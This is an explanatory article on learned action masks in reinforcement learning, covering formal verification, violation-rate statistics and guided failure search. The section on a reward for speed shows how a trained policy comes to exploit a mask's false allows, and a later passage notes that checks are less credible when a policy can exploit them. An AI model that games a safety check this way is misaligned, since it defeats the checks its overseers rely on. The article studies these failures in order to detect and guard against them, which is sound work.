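# Formal verification of learned action masks, and what measured violation rates leave unproved

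## Action masks, learned masks and a worked example

An action mask determines which actions a program, such as a game player or robot controller, can choose from at each step. Engineers use masks to exclude impossible moves and, in some systems, moves that would cause damage. Many masks are short lists of hand-written rules. Others are neural networks that learn from examples which actions to forbid, and these can be wrong in situations nobody has tested. Formal verification is the attempt to determine by mathematical proof whether a network makes such errors.

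Action masks come from reinforcement learning, where a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* gives each action a probability in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a lost game or a time limit, and its *return* is the total reward over that run.

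### How a mask removes an action

Most policies today are neural networks that read the state and output one score per action. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the score of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. Since exp is positive for every number, each action keeps some chance, however low its score. A mask is a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent may take action a in state s and 0 if it may not. The masked softmax multiplies every term by it:

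π_m(a | s) = m(s, a) · exp(z_a) / Σ_b m(s, b) · exp(z_b)

A forbidden action has a numerator of zero, so its probability is zero whatever its score. The probabilities of the permitted actions sum to one and keep the same proportions as before masking.

Programmers usually get the same effect by replacing the score of a forbidden action with a very large negative number. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions that all score 1.0 and so have probability 0.25 each. Replacing the third score with −100,000,000 raises the other three probabilities to 0.33 and makes the third "virtually zero"; in ordinary computer arithmetic it rounds to exactly zero. If the mask forbids every action, the formula divides zero by zero, while the replacement method gives every action the same score and therefore equal probability.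 A designer has to decide separately what the agent does in such a state.

Masking also changes what the agent learns. Huang and Ontañón show that the training signal for a masked action's score is zero, so the policy isn't trained to avoid that action. They tested this in a small strategy game where the agent commands workers to harvest resources. On the largest map, a random choice of which unit to command has a 2 in 576 chance of being valid. Agents trained with a mask reached an average return of 40 on every map size, while agents that were instead penalized for invalid actions never averaged more than 1 on any map except the smallest. But when Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return on the largest map fell to about 17. The masked agents had relied on the mask to exclude invalid actions, so the safety of such agents depends on the mask.

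### Hand-written and learned masks

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) sorts masks for finite lists of actions by purpose. Many only remove actions that are pointless in the current state, and people usually design these by hand. Others permit only actions that some method has found to be safe.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a hand-written mask, for Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Its rule for going down a floor requires that the player is standing on a downward ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Its rule for making a stone pickaxe requires a crafting table, one piece of wood and one piece of stone, and that the player doesn't already have a pickaxe at least as good. Anyone can read such rules and compare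 them with the game's code.

The alternative, as *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) notes, is to learn the mask with a trained model. One reason to do so is that checking actions directly can require a lot of computation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of civil engineering, where each action refines the design of a building and checking whether the new design is permissible may take extensive simulation. Another reason is that the exact information about valid actions available in a simulator is often unavailable on a physical robot.

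Any mask can fail in two ways. A *false allow* permits an action that is unsafe in that state, and a *false block* forbids one that is safe. An action's safety depends on more than the next moment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) counts an action as verified only if every state it can lead to is safe and also offers a verified action, and so on to the end of the episode. Its safety check may reject safe actions but never accepts unsafe ones. Shields, which compute the permitted actions from a model of the environment, are likewise designed to rule out false allows, at the risk of false blocks. This is sensible when accidents are the concern, because a false block typically just reduces performance, unless it removes the last safe action and leaves the agent stuck. A learned mask, by contrast, can make either kind of error.

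### Neuro-symbolic Action Masking

*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) presents a method for the common situation where people know the rules but the agent cannot directly see the facts they apply to. One of its test problems is Visual Sudoku, in which the agent gets a picture of a partly filled board with handwritten digits and writes one number per step. It may write a 3 in a cell only if the row and the column contain no 3 yet. The difficulty lies in reading the picture, since the rule itself is trivial.

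The method works with *propositions*, statements that are true or false of a state, such as "cell (1,2) contains a 3". Each action has a *precondition*, a logical formula over the propositions that must hold before the agent may take it. A *domain constraint* specifies which combinations of propositions can be true together. For instance, no cell can contain two numbers. A five-by-five board needs 125 propositions, and its constraint has 782 clauses.

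1. Before training starts, software compiles the domain constraint into a logic circuit. The circuit can spread probability over complete descriptions of the board, and any description that breaks the constraint gets probability zero.
2. At each step a neural network, the gating function, reads the picture and sets the parameters of the circuit. Every possible description now has a probability.
3. The agent takes the single most likely description.
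4. It checks the precondition of each action against that description and notes a 1 if the precondition holds and a 0 if it does not.
5. It multiplies the probabilities from its policy by these ones and zeros, rescales them so that they sum to one, and draws an action.

The last two steps are the masked softmax again, with an inferred mask in place of a given one.

The network receives no digit labels. After each action, the training procedure records only whether the states before and after it both respect the domain constraint. If they do, the action counts as permissible in the state where it was taken. The circuit estimates the probability that the action is permissible by adding up the probabilities of all descriptions in which the precondition holds, and training moves this estimate towards the recorded answer.

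Han and colleagues write that the agent can "formally verify" each precondition. Step 4 is exact logic, but it is applied to the description from step 3, and the accuracy of that description depends entirely on the network. If a row contains a 3 and the network reads it as a 5, the mask will permit a second 3 in that row (a false allow) and forbid a 5 that would have been valid (a false block). The domain constraint doesn't prevent this if a board with a 5 in that cell is also possible. Step 3 also discards the network's uncertainty, so a reading with a probability of 51% has the same effect on the mask as one with 99%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can misjudge preconditions early in training, and the violation rates they measured over training stayed above zero on all 16 tasks.

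The training signal also covers only the next step, so a number that breaks no rule when it is placed counts as permissible even if it makes the board impossible to complete. In a puzzle, the agent only loses some reward, but the same gap would be serious for a machine that needs several steps to stop.

### Feasibility classification

Zabounidis and colleagues predict action validity directly from the state, without propositions. Their network first turns the state into a list of features, which several output layers share. One layer produces the policy's scores, another estimates future reward, and a small classifier for each action estimates the probability that the action is valid in that state.

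During training, the hand-written mask filters the agent's actions and provides the labels the classifiers learn from. Training gives more weight to classification errors that would change the policy a lot, so a mistake about an action the agent is likely to choose counts for more than one about an action it would ignore. At deployment, a mask predicted by the classifiers replaces the hand-written one. An action counts as permitted if its classifier outputs more than 0.5, and the masked softmax uses this predicted mask.

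The table gives the average returns in Craftax for the strongest of the three network designs that Zabounidis and colleagues tried.

| Training | Return with the true mask | Return with the predicted mask |
|---|---|---|
| True mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| True mask and classifiers, errors weighted by difficulty only | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| True mask and classifiers, errors weighted by effect on the policy | 48.8 | 43.2 |

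An agent trained without any mask reached 43.9. An agent that loses its hand-written mask performs roughly as well as this when given the learned mask, whereas its performance collapses with no mask at all.

This performance result is solid and held across the designs, but it is much weaker evidence about false allows. Most invalid actions in Craftax do nothing, so permitting one wastes a turn and barely affects the return. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the classifiers are right 99% of the time. But only five to eight of the 43 actions are typically valid in a given state, so a classifier that rejected every action would be right in 81% to 88% of cases. If one judgement in a hundred is wrong, a mask with 43 entries contains on average one error in every two or three states.

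Which entries are wrong matters more than how many. Going down a floor is valid in very few states, so a classifier that always forbade it would almost never be wrong, but the agent would never leave the first floor. Zabounidis and colleagues warn about this kind of false block and advise practitioners to prioritize accuracy on rare actions. Wrongly allowing an action can be fatal. In the simpler version of Craftax, touching lava ends the episode, which the mask is partly meant to prevent. A learned mask is at least an explicit object, so people can compare its predictions with the true mask before deployment and correct the errors they find, though any they miss will remain.

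### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle drives towards a wall. Its state consists of two whole numbers, the distance d to the wall (from 0 to 20) and the speed v (from 0 to 4). In each step the agent adds 1, 0 or −1 to the speed to get the new speed v', which cannot go below 0 or above 4. The vehicle then moves, and d falls by v'. The vehicle has crashed if d drops below 0, but reaching d = 0 is not a crash.

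An action is safe here if the vehicle can still avoid the crash after it. The shortest way to stop is to brake in every following step, which takes the vehicle v' units now, then v' − 1, and so on down to 1. These numbers add up to v'(v' + 1)/2. The exact mask therefore permits an action if and only if

d ≥ v'(v' + 1)/2

An agent that obeys this mask always has a permitted action. After any permitted action, the remaining distance is at least v'(v' − 1)/2, which is exactly what the next lower speed requires, so braking is always permitted next.

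Now suppose that a small neural network has learned the mask from examples. It uses the function ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The learned mask permits an action if

d − v' − ReLU(v' − 1) − ReLU(v' − 2) ≥ 0

| New speed v' | Distance the exact mask requires | Distance the learned mask requires |
|---|---|---|
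| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

The network lacks one more term, ReLU(v' − 3), and so the two masks disagree when d = 9 and v' = 4. There are 105 states and three actions in each, which makes 315 decisions. The learned mask gets three of them wrong: at distance 9 it lets the vehicle speed up from 3 to 4, and it lets a vehicle that already has speed 4 keep it, whether the agent chooses 0 or +1. All three are false allows. (A mask that required a distance of 11 for speed 4 would have the opposite fault, a false block at d = 10.)

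One of these decisions is enough for a crash. In the following episode the vehicle starts from a standstill at distance 20.

| Step | State (d, v) | Action | Next state (d, v) | Exact mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 0) | +1 | (19, 1) | permits | permits |
| 2 | (19, 1) | +1 | (17, 2) | permits | permits |
| 3 | (17, 2) | 0 | (15, 2) | permits | permits |
| 4 | (15, 2) | +1 | (12, 3) | permits | permits |
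| 5 | (12, 3) | 0 | (9, 3) | permits | permits |
| 6 | (9, 3) | +1 | (5, 4) | forbids | permits |
| 7 | (5, 4) | −1 | (2, 3) | forbids | forbids |
| 8 | (2, 3) | −1 | (0, 2) | forbids | forbids |
| 9 | (0, 2) | −1 | (−1, 1), crash | forbids | forbids |

From step 7 on, both masks forbid all three actions, and in the table the vehicle brakes as hard as it can. It needed 10 units to stop and had 9. The learned mask is wrong at one step of this episode and right at the other eight, including the last three, when the crash can no longer be avoided. The crash comes three steps after the error. At step 6 the next state, (5, 4), is not a crash, so a training signal based only on the next state would have marked the fatal action as acceptable.

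### What it means to verify a mask

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes formal verification as yielding a mathematical proof that a neural network has or lacks some important property. For the vehicle, the property is that in every state, the exact mask permits every action that the learned mask permits. The property is false, and the state (9, 3) with the action +1 is a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which it fails.

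A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues describe the opposite case, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none. They class it as complete because it confirms every true property, but it also confirms any false property whose counterexamples it misses. Someone who declares the mask safe after driving the vehicle through a thousand test episodes without a crash is following the same procedure.

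Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. They compute guaranteed limits on the network's outputs and check the property against those limits. *FAME* (2026) explains that the limits can be too loose to prove a true property, in which case the tool returns "don't know".

The scoring of the yearly competition for such tools shows how much weight the field puts on soundness. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers still call neural network verification "an open problem".

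For the vehicle, a loop over the 315 decisions is a sound and complete verifier, and it finds the three false allows in well under a second. This works because the states are few enough to list. But the picture of a five-by-five board in Visual Sudoku has 19,600 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^19,600 pictures to check.

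## What a measured violation rate establishes

When a mask has too many possible inputs to list, developers usually test it instead. They run the agent and report how often it breaks a safety requirement, which is called the violation rate. The rate's usefulness depends on what they counted, how many trials they ran, and how closely the trials resemble later use.

### Rates measured for learned masks

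Han and colleagues count an episode as a violation if the agent takes even one forbidden action. Across their 16 tasks, the final rates for Neuro-symbolic Action Masking run from 0.1% on ordinary two-by-two Sudoku to 6.1% on two-by-two Visual Sudoku, which uses handwritten digits. On five-by-five Visual Sudoku the rate is 2.5%, compared with 53.7% for the best competing method and 100% for a standard learning algorithm without a mask.

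That is a big improvement, but the figure measures the mask and the policy together. A false allow is counted only if the agent then picks the action, so an episode can have no violations even if the mask permits several wrong moves on a board. Han and colleagues also recorded the violations during training, while both networks were still changing, so the rate doesn't describe any single finished mask. Their results table gives each rate without an error range or the number of episodes measured.

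*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures false allows more directly. Its system, FOCAL, controls simulated robots and vehicles and includes a *hazard critic*, a network that estimates the worst violation to expect after a given action. At each step FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, drops those for which the critic predicts a violation, and carries out the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If the critic predicts a violation for all 16, FOCAL takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard. The critic therefore acts as a learned mask over the candidates.

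Keswani and colleagues ran the trained agents and compared the critic's classification of each executed action with what happened afterwards. They called a step unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode.

| Task | Steps | Unsafe steps the critic permitted | Safe steps the critic rejected | Permitted steps that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 100% |
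| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 100% |
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |

The size of an error rate depends heavily on the denominator. On DroneRun, the critic permitted 25.7% of the unsafe steps. The same errors make up 5.6% of the steps it permitted and, calculated from the table, about 3.5% of all steps. By the benchmark's usual criterion, which only requires the average cost per episode to stay under a limit, FOCAL was safe on every task, but Keswani and colleagues themselves write that it gives no guarantee for individual states.

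Labelling steps in hindsight has a drawback too, because the label depends partly on what the agent did later. In the nine-step episode above, every step precedes the vehicle's crash, so hindsight marks all nine as unsafe, and the learned mask permitted six of them (67%). The exact mask marks only the actions in steps 6 to 9 as unsafe, and the learned mask permitted one of those four (25%). Hindsight can also miss an unsafe action if the episode ends before its consequences arrive.

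On AntVelocity and SwimmerVelocity the agents committed no violations, so there were no unsafe steps on which to test the critic. The share of unsafe steps it would wrongly permit is zero divided by zero, and Keswani and colleagues rightly print a dash instead of 0%. A test with no violations can't show how the critic treats unsafe actions, but it does put an upper bound on how often violations occur.

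### The limit that a clean test supports

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of a violation and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean test would be. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p for which a clean test would have had a chance below 5%. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

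p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is the *95% upper confidence limit*.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

A test of 10,000 decisions without a violation supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the mask and agent together violate the requirement in at most about 3 of 10,000 decisions. Supporting a limit of one in a billion requires about three billion clean decisions, which would take nine and a half years at ten decisions per second. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this particular mask is within the limit.

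*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, provides a real example of the table's first row. In a control test, the evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 0.1391 on its rate of wrong admissions. The evaluator passes because this limit is below a tolerance of 0.20 fixed in advance. The count of zero is used only to calculate the limit. The protocol does not extend this result to kinds of components outside the test.

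A better statistical method would not remove this limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result by comparing two data sources that can produce the same constant sample. For masks, suppose one never causes a violation and another causes one in each trial with probability slightly below 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the tester's accepted risk of a wrong approval. The second mask has a probability above δ of completing n trials without a violation, in which case the tester sees exactly what the first mask would have produced. Any rule that approves the first mask after n clean trials therefore approves the second with probability above δ. With δ = 0.05, the threshold 1 − δ^(1/n) is the same expression as before.

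*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that if the rate of harm is below a certain threshold, a clean result from a fixed test budget is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the test prompts are.

### From decisions to episodes

A rate per decision can look tiny and still be alarming for a whole episode. If each of T decisions has an independent probability p of a violation, the probability of at least one in the episode is

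1 − (1 − p)^T

The limit of 3 in 10,000 from the clean test of 10,000 decisions allows a violation in 3% of 100-decision episodes and 26% of 1,000-decision episodes. Counting episodes instead of decisions gives the same result for the longer episodes. If the test consisted of ten episodes of 1,000 decisions each, all ten were clean, and the limit on the share of episodes with a violation is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

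Converting per-episode violation rates to per-decision rates can also change how far apart two results look. In Han and colleagues' handwritten Sudoku, the agent fills one cell per step, so an episode has at most 4 decisions on the smallest board and 25 on the largest. Assuming full-length episodes and independent errors, violations in 6.1% of episodes on the smallest board correspond to about one violation in 64 decisions, and violations in 2.5% of episodes on the largest board correspond to about one in 1,000. The difference between the boards grows from a factor of about 2.5 per episode to about 15 per decision.

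The vehicle's learned mask gets three of 315 decisions wrong. Suppose an agent makes one of these three decisions once in 100,000 on average. A test of 10,000 decisions shows no violations with probability (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. The tester would then report an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which is correct, since the true rate is thirty times lower. But over a million decisions, the vehicle should make about ten of these wrong decisions and crash each time. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each making one decision per second, would have a crash every 100 seconds on average.

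### When the assumptions fail

The limit of 3/n rests on independent trials, on test conditions that match later use, and on reliable detection of violations.

Steps within an episode are rarely independent, because each state depends on the one before. The usual FOCAL evaluation runs 20 episodes per trained policy. If the 20,000 clean steps on AntVelocity came from 20 episodes, the formula gives a limit of 0.015% when applied to steps and 13.9% when applied to episodes. Correlation between steps invalidates the limit for steps, but the limit for episodes still holds as long as the episodes are independent. If every step in a bad episode were a violation, as many as 13.9% of all steps could be violations. In the extreme case, a vehicle that always starts at distance 20 and follows a fixed rule drives the same episode every time, so a million clean runs count as only one trial. It is therefore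 safer to count episodes and to draw a new starting state for each one.

It is harder to ensure that the test matches actual use. All three errors in the vehicle's mask involve speed 4. An agent that never goes faster than 3 will never encounter them, so its violation rate will be zero however long the test lasts. A faster agent with the same mask may crash on the first day. The rate depends on the mask, the agent and the environment together, so a tester who replaces or retrains any of them has to start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They observe that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate one site's figure from the other's. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity,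 so confidence in the repaired program has to come from a long failure-free run after the fix.

A detector that misses half of all violations doubles the limit, so a clean report on 10,000 decisions supports a limit of 6 in 10,000. For the vehicle, a detector that looks for a crash in the next state passes the fatal acceleration at distance 9, and if the test also ends every episode after eight steps, it never records the crash. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that a stricter judge, who also flags borderline cases, raises the rate being measured, so any limit holds only for the scoring rule that produced it.

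### A gate that passed without running its checks

Detection can also fail completely. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, an automated check that decides whether a new version of a program can be released. The program searched stored sensor readings for certain conditions. One day the gate finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass, although it had run neither of its two false-alarm checks and only six of its eight consistency checks. This went on for about two weeks.

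The cause was a database that nobody had initialized in the test environment. Every check that needed it produced an error, and the gate correctly recorded these checks as unavailable. To decide on false alarms, the gate then counted failures only among checks that had produced a result, and passed the build if the count was zero. There were no results, so the count was zero. The consistency rule also went wrong, because it blocked the build only if the combined result was "false", and so did not block it when the result was "no answer".

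In terms of the formula, this gate had zero violations in zero trials. The upper limit 1 − 0.05^(1/n) approaches 1 as n approaches 0, so the result is compatible with any violation rate.

Jeon repaired the gate by making it compare the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, which it derives from the check definitions. The gate also has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which it treats as a failure. The next build failed on the same six of eight checks that had been passing for two weeks. Jeon recommends testing any gate with an input on which every check fails to run, since an input on which everything works will never expose this fault.

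Outsiders can't inspect the anonymous system, but the case requires little trust because the decision rule plainly passes an empty set. The repair shows whether a check ran, but not whether the check can detect anything. Separate work on the same system found a detector that fired with a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped working, the repaired gate would still have reported a pass. A tester of learned masks can guard against this by planting known violations and confirming that the detector reports them.

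### Why testing does not reach very low rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes these limits for a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one computer on test would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. A flight computer handles about ten inputs per second, or 360,000 per mission, so the permitted failure probability per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

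Butler and Finelli then consider ways to save time. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the trend. They fitted such trends to six programs from an earlier experiment, and finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

Masks can also be made redundant by training several and letting them vote, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. Even a test that finds no joint failures is weak evidence of independence, because such failures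 can be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times as often as independence would imply, yet a test of 100 years would most likely miss it.

Faster testing is the only way around the problem that they partly concede. A system that makes one decision per day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.32 years of testing. They set this case aside because flight computers make decisions more often than that and, in 1993, could not run much faster than real time.

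This part of the argument is now weaker for systems that can be tested in simulation. A simulator as simple as the vehicle's can run a million decisions per second on an ordinary computer, so three billion decisions without a violation take 50 minutes. Testing to the flight computer's target would take about 34 years on one such machine, or under two weeks on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment works and recognizes a wrong answer. A billion simulated decisions provide little evidence about braking distance if the simulator gets that distance wrong. The earlier estimates of testing time still apply to a robot that has to be tested physically.

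### Adding prior evidence

The analysis so far uses only the test results, but developers usually also know how a system was designed, how similar systems have fared, and perhaps which of its properties have been proved. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The assessor first expresses their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and then updates it with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the resulting confidence that the failure rate is at most some bound b as the probability that the rate is at most b and all n tests succeed, divided by the probability that all n tests succeed.

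Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach, and they used it in 1993 to show how little a failure-free test adds. For an assessor with practically no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Such an assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of completing a billion more. In one of their examples with a stronger prior, an assessor gives a program an even chance of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of only a thousand hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must already have put the chance at 45.8% before the test, which raises it by only 4.2 percentage points.

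The case for prior evidence is stronger if it supports the belief that a system has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini call this the *probability of perfection*, and in 2011 they wanted to see more emphasis on it. Suppose an assessor has good grounds to be 90% sure that a mask never causes a violation, and no idea about the rate if it does. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how to handle such incomplete beliefs: update every prior that fits the evidence and report the worst result. Here the worst case puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above the bound b, where faults are hardest to notice. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most b is then

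0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − b)^n)

For a bound of one in a billion, this reaches 95% after about 750 million clean trials, a quarter of the three billion needed without prior evidence. If the assessor starts at 50% instead of 90%, the number is 2.94 billion, and the prior has saved almost nothing. Someone who starts at 95% needs no tests. (This 95% is a degree of belief about one mask, so it isn't quite the same claim as the confidence limit above.)

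The Bayesian reply is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the prior rather than the tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independent trials and finds that, when the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor should eventually lose confidence as clean runs accumulate. If results can be correlated, a long series of successes is also consistent with a system that is slightly worse than required and whose successes tend to cluster.

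A development method's good record is usually too little evidence to justify starting at 90%. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, an assessor who starts out ignorant and sees a method succeed in all of n projects should expect it to succeed in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight, and a success here means a product that met the extreme requirement, which nobody can readily measure. A mathematical proof that the mask has no false allows would be much better grounds. The assessor would still need some idea of how often such proofs turn out to be wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting those figures.

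## Why tested masks fail in states the tests did not reach

The confidence limits above assume that an agent meets the same mix of states in use as in the test. This assumption is fragile because the agent's own actions determine which states it meets. Let d_π(s) be the share of its decisions that an agent with policy π makes in state s, and let F(s) be the set of false allows in s. The share of decisions in which the agent takes a false allow is then

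rate = Σ_s d_π(s) · Σ_{a in F(s)} π_m(a | s)

The set F depends only on the mask and the environment, but the other two factors change whenever developers retrain the policy. The retrained policy may go directly to false allows that the tested policy never reached.

### How a reward for speed leads to the mask's errors

Suppose the vehicle has to come within 5 units of the wall as fast as possible. It loses one point per step, and the episode ends when it arrives. The best policy is to take the highest speed the mask permits at every step. The table shows this policy starting from a standstill.

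| Starting distance | Steps with the exact mask | Steps with the learned mask | After arrival with the learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 4 | crash |
| 16 | 5 | 5 | can stop |
| 17 | 5 | 5 | can stop |
| 18 | 5 | 5 | can stop |
| 19 | 6 | 5 | crash |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | can stop |

When an episode starts at distance 15 or 19, the action that the mask wrongly allows at distance 9 saves a step, so training rewards the policy for using it. The crash comes three steps after arrival, when the episode is already over, so a penalty for crashing would never take effect. If the tester starts every episode at distance 20, the policy will pass every test, however many are run, but still crash every time it starts from 15.

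The same thing can happen with any learned mask. Where the mask is right, it blocks actions that are too fast to be safe. A policy that gains from such actions can therefore take them only where the mask wrongly allows them, and training reinforces this as it would any other improvement.

The fault can also be extremely rare under one policy and routine under another. Suppose a cautious test agent accelerates at random in 1% of steps, starts at distance 15 and has no time limit. It takes the wrongly allowed action only if it follows its first acceleration with three more in a row, since any slower start uses up too much distance. The probability is 0.01³, or one in a million episodes, so a test of a million episodes would miss the fault 37% of the time. A program that tries all 81 possible sequences of four actions would find it immediately, because one of those sequences triggers it.

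*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, including safety filters. It finds that the checks that take the least time and resources to query tend to be the least credible, and that credibility falls further when a policy can exploit the check. It notes that one way to validate a check is to search for inputs on which its score is wrong.

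### Searching with a failure predictor

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how much faster such a search can find failures than random testing. The experiments used two simulated agents, one that drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and one that controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The experimenters chose only the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the initial posture) and took them from the same distribution as an ordinary test, so random testing could eventually have found every one of these failures.

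Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. A good agent provides few failures to learn from. After 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker and fell more often. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew a batch of starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated with new batches until the agent failed.

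| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The counts are medians over five agents. On the humanoid task, the time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the training took. Most evaluators would stop much earlier and wrongly conclude that the agent never falls.

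Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random tests, 36 of them never failed, so those results could not be used to rank the 36. The version chosen using guided tests was over three times as reliable as the one chosen using random tests.

The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed. A simpler search, which reran only the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one humanoid agent because it had learned to handle those conditions, although it still failed under other conditions.

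### Estimating the rate of rare failures

A guided search finds failures far more often than they occur in use, so the raw count overstates the rate. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of case x under ordinary conditions and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. C_i is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

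P̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] · C_i

If the tester draws a case a thousand times as often as it occurs in use, each failure in that case is weighted by 1/1000. The estimate then equals the true rate on average, as long as the tester's sampling distribution q gives a nonzero probability to every case that can both occur in use and fail.

For the cautious vehicle, the tester could raise the probability of accelerating from 1% to 50% once the vehicle is moving. The vehicle then takes the falsely allowed action in one of eight episodes. Each of those episodes has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, and one eighth of that weight gives the correct rate of one in a million. With 800 episodes sampled this way, the standard error is about 9% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 114 million episodes to be as precise.

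If f(x) is the true probability of failure in case x, the most efficient q is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). Uesato and colleagues replaced f with their predictor and measured how many episodes they needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The number fell from 11,000 to 750 on the driving task and from 510,000 to 15,000 on the humanoid task.

If the predictor underrates some kind of failure, the estimate will often be too low. Suppose the vehicle also has a brake fault that appears if it goes ten steps without accelerating after it starts moving. The cautious agent triggers this fault in 90% of episodes, but the tester's modified agent triggers it in only one of 1,024. A run of 800 episodes then has a 46% chance of missing the fault, in which case the tester reports a failure rate of about one in a million instead of about 90%. A few ordinary tests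 would have exposed the fault. Uesato and colleagues recommend running both kinds of test in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

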